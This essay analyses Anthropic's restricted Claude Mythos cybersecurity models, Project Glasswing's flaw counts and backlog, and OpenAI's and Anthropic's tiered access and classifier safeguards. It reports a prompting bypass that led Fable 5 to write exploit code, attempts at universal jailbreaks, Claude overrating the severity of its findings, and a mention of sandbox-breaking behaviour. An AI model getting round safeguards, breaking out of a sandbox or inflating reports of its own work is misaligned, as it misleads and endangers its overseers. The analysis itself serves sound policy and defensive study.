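*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives the model's skill at exploiting flaws as one of Anthropic's main reasons for restricting it. But defenders mostly needed help finding flaws, so the restriction makes most sense if Mythos Preview was also much better at that than the models already available to the public.

At first sight it was. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations and found 142% more in April than the 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. But the organisations were also spending more on the search, with up to $100 million in credits from Anthropic alone. The number of flaws found is roughly

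**flaws found = flaws found per dollar × dollars spent**

An increase of 262% means 3.62 times as many flaws. If spending had tripled, the number of flaws found per dollar would have risen by only about 20%, and if spending had quadrupled, it would have fallen. This comparison slightly understates the model's effect, because the yield per dollar tends to fall anyway as the easy flaws run out. Without the partners' accounts, outsiders can't tell how much of the increase came from the model.

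Firefox is a better comparison because the same people searched the same program twice. Mozilla fixed 22 security flaws after a scan with Opus 4.6 and 271 after using Mythos Preview, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos finds 271 Firefox flaws*. According to Wiblin, Firefox had about 25 security fixes a month in 2025, about 65 in February and March, when Mozilla was using Opus 4.6 with custom search software, and 423 in April. He concludes that both the search software and the new model made a large difference. That seems right, though Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time.

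The results were very different for curl, a data-transfer program whose code is among the most heavily checked in the world. Its maintainers had already used several AI tools on it. Mythos Preview produced five findings, and one was a real security flaw of low severity. Epoch AI counts the other four as false alarms. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counts three false alarms and one ordinary bug. Curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, saw no evidence that the model found problems that earlier tools would have missed.

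One well-kept program can't represent all software. But the result does suggest that a project could get most of the benefit by using public models thoroughly, and that the model's advantage in Firefox came partly from flaws that nobody had yet looked for with AI. A start-up called AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. (Recognising a flaw that someone has already found is presumably easier than finding it.)

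Epoch AI thinks the practical gain from Mythos Preview may have been in sorting real flaws from false alarms. The model is good at writing exploits, so it can test whether a suspected flaw is real, which saves people time. This would have been valuable because their time soon became the limiting factor.

### The backlog of unfixed flaws

By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, most of them in the partners' own software. Anthropic had also searched over 1,000 open-source projects. Its update *Project Glasswing* (2026) states that the company had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of these projects, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. Many of the reports were recent, and a serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, so the low number of fixes was not yet a sign of failure.

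Anthropic's public dashboard shows how things stood half a year later. The figures cover open-source software only, and include flaws found by other Claude models. On 2 November, Anthropic (2026) listed:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, some without an outside check | 5,087 |
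| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |

A week later, the security company VulnCheck published Patrick Garrity's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a less favorable count that found only 217 flaws marked as fixed. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) compares these with another 4,866 flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers.

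Both counts of fixes come from Anthropic. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that the 629 are all the flaws maintainers have released a repair for, while the 217 are those marked "fixed" in Anthropic's detailed ledger. By the first count, maintainers had fixed about 12% of the flaws Anthropic reported, and by the second, about 4%.

Garrity also wrote that Anthropic had recorded just 15 more fixes since September. On the dashboard's broader measure, fixes rose from 421 to 629 over roughly the same period, so repairs had not stalled. But reports were arriving far faster than fixes, and the ledger's count of reported but unfixed flaws rose from 2,096 to 4,866. More than half of the backlog was therefore new to the ledger, and many maintainers were probably still within the 90 days they customarily get before the finder of a flaw makes it public.

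Maintainers made the 208 extra fixes in about eight weeks, or about 26 a week. At that pace, they would need more than three years to deal with the 4,458 reports still waiting, even if no more arrived. This rough estimate is too high if many of the reports are mistaken or trivial.

Many of the reports are probably wrong or describe minor flaws. Anthropic had sent 3,225 of them straight to maintainers, often at their request, without an outside firm checking them first. When curl's team assessed 34 reports from a later batch, they rejected 19, confirmed six as low in severity and were still considering the other nine. Claude also tends to overrate the severity of its findings. Among the flaws that both Claude and maintainers had rated as of September, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

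Checking possible flaws is a large part of the work. Anthropic acknowledged in *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it had the staff to review only about 6,000 of the 29,000 it had found by October. It launched a free scanner whose users triage the findings themselves. Maintainers get the information sooner, but they are already overloaded and now have to do more of the checking.

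Garrity doubts that the flaws mattered much, because attackers had used only two of the 442 that he could credit to Anthropic. That is weak evidence either way, because we should also see few attacks if defenders find and fix flaws before attackers know of them.

VulnCheck sells data about flaws, so it gains from attention to the subject, and its count leaves out the programme's main beneficiaries. Microsoft and Cisco can repair their own products without telling anyone which flaws Mythos Preview found. Companies with paid staff can also work much faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a tool for businesses in the spring, companies used the public model Claude Opus 4.7 to fix over 2,100 flaws in their own code. The poor record in open-source software is therefore weak evidence about Project Glasswing as a whole, but it does show that open-source projects needed more help.

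### How long did the head start last?

The length of this head start depends on how good a model an attacker needs and on how well other companies' safeguards work:

| Event in 2026 | Time after 7 April | Who then had a comparable ability? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, late April | Two to three weeks | OpenAI's customers, within the limits it set and for attacks that a slightly weaker model could manage |
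| Claude Fable 5, 9 June | Nine weeks | Anyone who got past safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model |
| Weights of GLM-5.3 | Under five months | Anyone with enough computing power, for attacks that didn't need a model as good as Mythos Preview |

Claude Fable 5 was a public model of the same class, also from Anthropic. Its release ended the restriction for people who wanted such a model for ordinary work, but probably not for attackers, or not completely. A fair estimate of the defenders' head start therefore ranges from two or three weeks for the simpler attacks to several months for the hardest ones.

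Some projects had a little more time. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, dated the fix for the OpenBSD flaw to 25 March, nearly two weeks before the announcement.

Even nine weeks is a short time for patching software. If Anthropic reported a flaw on the day of the announcement, the customary 90 days for fixing it would have lasted until 6 July, four weeks after the release of Claude Fable 5. A patch also protects only the people who install it. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the AI policy institute IAPS, cites a survey of organisations that run industrial equipment, in which only 15% installed patches at least monthly. According to IAPS, by April 2026 attackers started exploiting a flaw an average of 20 hours after its publication, down from 23 days in 2025.

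The head start was long enough for Mozilla, which made its 271 repairs within the first month, but much too short for volunteers with hundreds of reports to read. I doubt another few months would have helped them much, because they needed more people rather than more time with the model. The programme put most of its money into finding flaws, which had just become cheap. Up to $100 million of Anthropic's support came as credits for running the model, and only $4 million as donations that might pay for people. The credits could also pay for drafting repairs, but somebody still has to check and release them.

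### The dispute over hype

The announcement frightened many people, and critics soon asked whether it was meant to. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thought the danger was probably smaller than it sounded. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, he quotes a friend in cybersecurity who suspected Anthropic of "planting seeds in the hype garden". He also endorses another friend's point that outsiders can't separate real concern from fear used as marketing. Two months later, the security expert Bruce Schneier objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost none of the flaws had been patched.

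Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, agrees that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to attract attention. But he supported the restriction because security researchers he trusted had been warning for weeks about how good AI had become at this work. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who helps maintain the Linux operating system, had noticed about a month earlier that AI-written reports of flaws had gone from obvious rubbish to describing real problems.

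This last piece of evidence is a better reason for the alarm than for the restriction. If maintainers were already getting good reports from people using public models, attackers could use those models too, and Mythos Preview continued an existing trend.

Critics were more justified in objecting that nobody could check the claims. On the day of the announcement, maintainers had yet to fix over 99% of the flaws, so Anthropic couldn't responsibly describe them. Its claim to have found thousands of serious flaws was an estimate based on 198 reports that human experts had reviewed, agreeing exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. By late May, outside firms and Anthropic had assessed 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical, and confirmed only 62% as such. The claim of thousands still held, but the first sample had overstated the accuracy of the model's ratings.

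Anthropic published a hash of each secret finding to make it checkable later. A hash is a short code calculated from a document. Changing one letter of the document changes the code, and nobody can work backwards from the code to the text. Once Anthropic publishes the document, as it has promised, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the company already had that exact text in April. A matching hash doesn't show that the flaw was dangerous, or how much help the model had. Wiblin reasons that a company would be unlikely to make such a promise if it expected to be caught making false claims.

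Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, put the chance that people had overstated the model's abilities at 50%. He had overstated them himself in a video a few days after the announcement, when he described an AI that could break into almost any computer on Earth. He later withdrew that claim. He pointed out that a model could find serious flaws in every major operating system without being able to combine enough of them to break in.

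Other critics objected to who got the model. According to IAPS, the credits went mainly to large technology firms, and it was unclear how much would reach open-source maintainers directly. The known partners included none of the main manufacturers of the equipment that runs power stations and water plants, such as Siemens. Mythos Preview also cost about five times as much to use as Opus 4.6, so independent researchers could rarely afford it even with permission.

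Starting with large firms makes sense because one repair by Microsoft or Apple can protect hundreds of millions of people, and vetting fifty companies is easier than vetting fifty thousand volunteers. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that the company extended the programme in June. In October Anthropic merged the programme into a system of three access tiers, according to Todd in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. But the firms that received a free trial of the best available model in April were among those best able to pay for it, and their smaller competitors had to wait.

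The timing of the next release also invites suspicion. On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. It launched Claude Fable 5 eighteen days later. Anthropic can fairly reply that it said from the start that it hoped to release models of this class once it had better safeguards, and that in May it expected to do so soon. Still, after such a short interval Anthropic has to show that its safeguards work, and its earlier warnings make the need for proof greater.

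Marcus credits Anthropic with restraint, but notes that the public was relying on one chief executive's choice, and that a competitor might have chosen differently. He wants governments to decide what companies may release. The footnote in the system card supports him on one point, since even Anthropic's written policy would have allowed it to sell the model.

### The evidence compared with 2019

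Mythos reminded many readers of GPT-2, and some of the same people were involved in both cases. Jack Clark, who defended the GPT-2 decision as OpenAI's policy director, later co-founded Anthropic. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* compares the two cases and finds much stronger evidence for Mythos. Zvi's *Claude Mythos* similarly contrasts OpenAI's general precaution with the specific harm that Anthropic feared.

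| | GPT-2, February 2019 | Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm feared | Fake news, impersonation, spam | Attacks on software through unknown flaws |
| Evidence on the day | Sample texts, standard language tests and a list of possible misuses | Exploit tests, a few repaired flaws and hashes of others |
| Outsiders with the full model | A few journalists | Over 50 organisations, and testers including AISI |
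| Attackers' known use of earlier models | None known | Several serious cases |

The evidence in 2026 was stronger partly because hacking is easier to measure than propaganda. An exploit either works or it doesn't, and a maintainer can confirm a flaw by reading the code. In 2019 OpenAI had to guess whether readers would believe machine-written articles and whether believing them would lead to harm. The first surveys took months.

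Attackers had also already misused models weaker than Mythos Preview. IAPS describes how Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Claude in 2025 to automate 80 to 90% of an operation, and how a single attacker reportedly used AI in early 2026 to steal hundreds of millions of records from Mexican government bodies. Anthropic could therefore point to people who would want the better model. OpenAI could not do so in 2019, when its staff had found only talk of misuse on internet forums.

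The case for restricting Mythos Preview was much better than the case for restricting GPT-2, even if one accepts most of the critics' corrections. But outsiders are less able to check whether the fears were reasonable. OpenAI published the full GPT-2 after nine months, and anyone could then test it. Anthropic had no plans to release Mythos Preview, so outsiders have to judge it from the work of chosen testers and from flaws that become public one at a time, as maintainers fix them.

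## GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5: different access for different users

Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public because some people might have used it to attack software, so people who only wanted help with a spreadsheet couldn't use it either. Tiered access avoids this problem. The developer hosts the model and opens it to everyone at once, but reserves the riskiest uses for people whose identity and work it has checked. By June 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic were releasing their strongest public models this way.

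### OpenAI's three levels

OpenAI calls its arrangement Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes it as it stood on 7 May, two weeks after GPT-5.5's release.

Anyone could use GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards. Users OpenAI had vetted got the same model with fewer refusals, so that they could, for example, analyse malicious programs or check that a fix worked. The top level was a separate version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered as a limited preview to defenders of critical infrastructure. It also helped with penetration testing, which means attacking a system with the owner's permission to find its weak points.

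OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less than GPT-5.5, not to be much better at hacking, and didn't expect it to do better on every test. Someone who got past the public model's refusals would therefore have had roughly the same abilities as the vetted users, so the access levels were only as secure as those refusals.

Individuals and organisations apply for access on separate forms. OpenAI may ask what defensive work they do and which account they will use. It then weighs their identity, the risk, the intended use and their "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". Signing a contract doesn't guarantee a company access to GPT-5.5-Cyber. Approved users may work only on systems that they own or have explicit permission to test. OpenAI still blocks them from stealing passwords, spreading malicious programs and attacking other people's systems.

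### Anthropic's pair

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of vetted users, at first the partners in Project Glasswing. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Separate programs called classifiers scan requests to Fable 5 and its answers. When a classifier flags a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. Mythos 5 runs without the cybersecurity safeguards.

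An honest user is better off with a weaker answer from Opus 4.8 than with a refusal. The method also keeps the marginal risk low, because an attacker gets only what Opus 4.8 already offered. Besides cybersecurity, the classifiers cover biology, chemistry and distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers). Anthropic argues that such copies could spread without safeguards, which may be true, but blocking distillation also protects its business.

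Anthropic later published a list of what the cybersecurity classifiers are supposed to do:

| Kind of request | Examples | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water supplies | Blocks |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Blocks |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can also find | Allows many, blocks a large share |
| Benign | Fixing known flaws, reading logs, teaching | Allows, apart from mistakes |

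Security staff routinely do penetration testing. Anthropic writes that it differs from a crime in who does it and with what authority. A classifier receives only the text, not this information.

Anthropic deliberately blocks part of the low-risk group as a "safety margin", so a request has to look clearly safe to get through. This margin helps to explain how Anthropic could launch so soon after warning that no company had good enough safeguards. It had called making safeguards both strong and precise a major challenge, and it seems to have given up some precision to make them strong.

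### Nineteen days offline

The US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after Fable 5's public release. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order required the company to cut off foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone. Both models became available again on 1 July.

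Anthropic found that several weaker models, including GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration. If so, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing new. Anthropic was defending its own product, but it named the models it compared. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms during routine programming.

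The bypass was narrow. Developers worry more about a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, because anyone who learned it could in effect turn Fable 5 into Mythos 5. Before the launch, outsiders spent over 1,000 hours looking for one in return for rewards, without success. Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks that preventing such jailbreaks completely is probably impossible, and aims to make them slow and costly enough to catch in time.

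### One request at every level

Suppose a hospital's system administrator reads that researchers have published a flaw in software her server runs. She asks a model to check whether the server is affected and to prove the answer by exploiting the flaw. The proof would be useful to her because some other protection might already stop the attack, but a criminal targeting hospitals could make the same request.

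OpenAI's announcement includes a very similar example, and Anthropic's list suggests how its pair would respond:

| Level | Is the server affected? | Proof by attacking it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, public | Helps her check the version and find the repair | Refuses |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | The same, and demonstrates the flaw on a separate test system | Refuses to touch the live server |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | The same | Tries the attack and reports what happened |
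| Fable 5 | Probably helps, but may pass the request to Opus 4.8 | Passes the request to Opus 4.8, which has safeguards of its own |
| Mythos 5 | Helps | Probably helps |

Most of what the administrator needs is in the middle column, and she can get much of it from the public models. She can then install the repair without proving that the attack works. The restriction is a bigger problem for her when no repair exists yet, or when installing one would mean shutting down a ward's equipment, because she would then want to know how real the danger is.

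At the top level, OpenAI has checked who she is, but that doesn't establish that the server belongs to her hospital. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and expects to widen access as it becomes more confident about who is using the model, which systems they are targeting and whether they have permission. On 5 November it launched a successor, GPT-6 Cyber. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) describes the model as built to keep such research "in scope", presumably meaning on systems the user has permission to test.

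### How often do the safeguards get it wrong?

A safeguard can fail by blocking a harmless request or by letting a harmful one through. Outsiders would need to know how often each happens to judge the safeguard. OpenAI gave neither rate when it announced its three levels. Anthropic has published more, but most of its figures don't measure these rates.

At launch, Anthropic said that Fable 5's classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions, a figure that includes both correct and mistaken blocks. Suppose they intervened in 4% of sessions, and one session in 1,000 was malicious. Out of 1,000 sessions, the classifiers would interrupt 40, and at least 39 of those would belong to people who meant no harm. Because attackers are so rare, nearly everyone a safeguard stops is innocent, as with OpenAI's detector for GPT-2.

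An average over all sessions also hides how unevenly the safeguards affect users. A novelist may never trigger the classifiers. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that, for security staff, the safeguards on its public models "block most cyber work". Biologists faced even tighter restrictions at first. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, including people's questions about their own test results, because the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months. An update on 7 August reduced these blocks by about 85%, but professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model.

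The next large improvement came with Claude Fable 5.2, on 9 November. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that early tests showed about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1, with about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. If few blocks were in other areas, cybersecurity must have accounted for about three-quarters of them before the change (0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 40 = 55). Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. A company can reduce blocks by better distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones or by letting more of both through, and these percentages aren't enough to tell which it did.

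There is less evidence on how often the safeguards miss harmful requests. One of Anthropic's outside partners sent Fable 5 harmful requests, with and without 30 publicly known tricks for getting past safeguards, and the model complied with none. But each attempt was a single message, and a determined attacker would keep rephrasing.

The most informative test so far may be SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) covers versions of the model with different safeguards switched off. With the classifiers off, an early version rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening, which earlier models had refused. With all safeguards on, the model refused every time, so the classifiers had masked a weakness in the layer beneath them. SecureBio reported its first findings on 30 October, and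 OpenAI had supplied new versions by 6 November. The corrected model refused every request even without the classifiers.

### Vetting by December 2026

OpenAI had also divided access to the original GPT-6 Astra in September, keeping its most advanced hacking functions for a group of testers. The division mattered more than in May because Astra had built working exploits for unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system, according to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026).

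Anthropic reorganised its vetting on 6 October by merging Project Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program, which has three tiers called Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access. Higher tiers bring fewer blocks but stricter checks on identity and security, according to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026). Defense Access is enough for investigating break-ins and analysing malicious programs. Penetration testing requires Red Team Access, which only organisations can get. The hospital administrator could therefore apply on her own for help with diagnosis, but the hospital would have to apply before Claude could test its server by attacking it.

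All three tiers include the Mythos models. The latest, Mythos 5.2, is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2. Anthropic reviews applications itself and blocks prohibited uses for every participant (Lagonsin, 2026, *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence*). Biologists have a separate Life Sciences Verification Program.

Anthropic also offers Mythos 5.2 to business customers outside the vetting programme if they use it through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and tracks the repairs. This restricts what the model is used for rather than who uses it. It suits a company that wants to check its own programs and doesn't need to attack anything. The restriction is imperfect because a customer might scan open-source code that thousands of other companies also run.

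### Stolen and borrowed accounts

Giving some accounts more access than others makes those accounts worth stealing. In 2020 Liam Porr got around GPT-3's application process by having a PhD student run his prompts, which a better application form would not have prevented.

OpenAI forbids approved users from sharing or reselling their access, or building it into products for customers. Since 1 June, it has required individual members who use its most permissive models to log in with a phishing-resistant method, which prevents a fake login page from capturing what a thief needs to get in. Organisations can confirm that their own login system is phishing-resistant. Anthropic has given Defense Access users until 15 December to make a similar change. They must also stop using API keys, which are codes that identify a program to the server and work for anyone who copies them.

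These rules make theft harder but don't stop an approved employee from using the model on a friend's behalf. The companies rely on monitoring to catch that. By default, Anthropic keeps all requests to its Mythos-class models, and the answers, for 30 days so that it can look for attacks spread over many harmless-looking requests. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) says security specialists get fewer filters in exchange for closer surveillance. That is uncomfortable for a firm whose requests describe its clients' unrepaired weaknesses. *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, by the research firm Forrester, adds that "safety monitoring" is now close to "potential government visibility".

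### Who counts as a defender?

OpenAI and Anthropic themselves decide which users get which access. OpenAI's criterion about strengthening the wider ecosystem favours firms such as Cisco and Intel, whose products protect millions of people, over a lone administrator who strengthens only her own hospital. The criterion makes sense if places are scarce, but it sends help to the defenders who already have the most resources. OpenAI's published overview mentions no way to appeal to anyone outside the company.

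Small defenders can apply to Anthropic for Defense Access if they are independent researchers, volunteers who maintain open-source software or people who hunt for flaws in return for rewards. Anthropic has also promised $35 million in credits for open-source security, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

Foreign defenders have had even less say. In June they lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under an order aimed at foreign nationals, regardless of their work. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that when officials began to relax the order on 26 June, they first approved Mythos 5 for American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Mythos 5.1 was also open only to selected American organisations until October. A hospital in Lyon may run the same software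 as one in Boston, so a criminal who breaks into the first could use what he learns to attack the second.

### Broad or narrow?

A company that approves only a few users can know them well. Suppose that each year one approved account in 1,000 ends up with someone who would misuse it. A programme with 200 members would have a case about every five years. One with 20,000 members would have about 20 a year, and its staff would know far less about each member. The larger programme would also have a hundred times as many defenders looking for flaws, although each extra member would, on average, protect fewer people.

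Unlike leaked weights, a stolen account stops working once the company notices and closes it. The harm from a mistake therefore depends on what the account allows and how quickly the company notices. That favours approving many users for diagnosis and repair but few for live attacks, where a thief could do serious damage in an afternoon. Both companies' access levels roughly follow this pattern.

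Skilled researchers who work alone fit these access rules worst. Anthropic will let them analyse a flaw, but not test it as a penetration tester would unless they belong to an organisation. Belonging to one is weak evidence of honesty, since criminals can register companies too, but it gives Anthropic somebody to hold responsible. Like any restriction, the exclusion helps only against attacks that open-weight models such as GLM-5.3 can't yet carry out.
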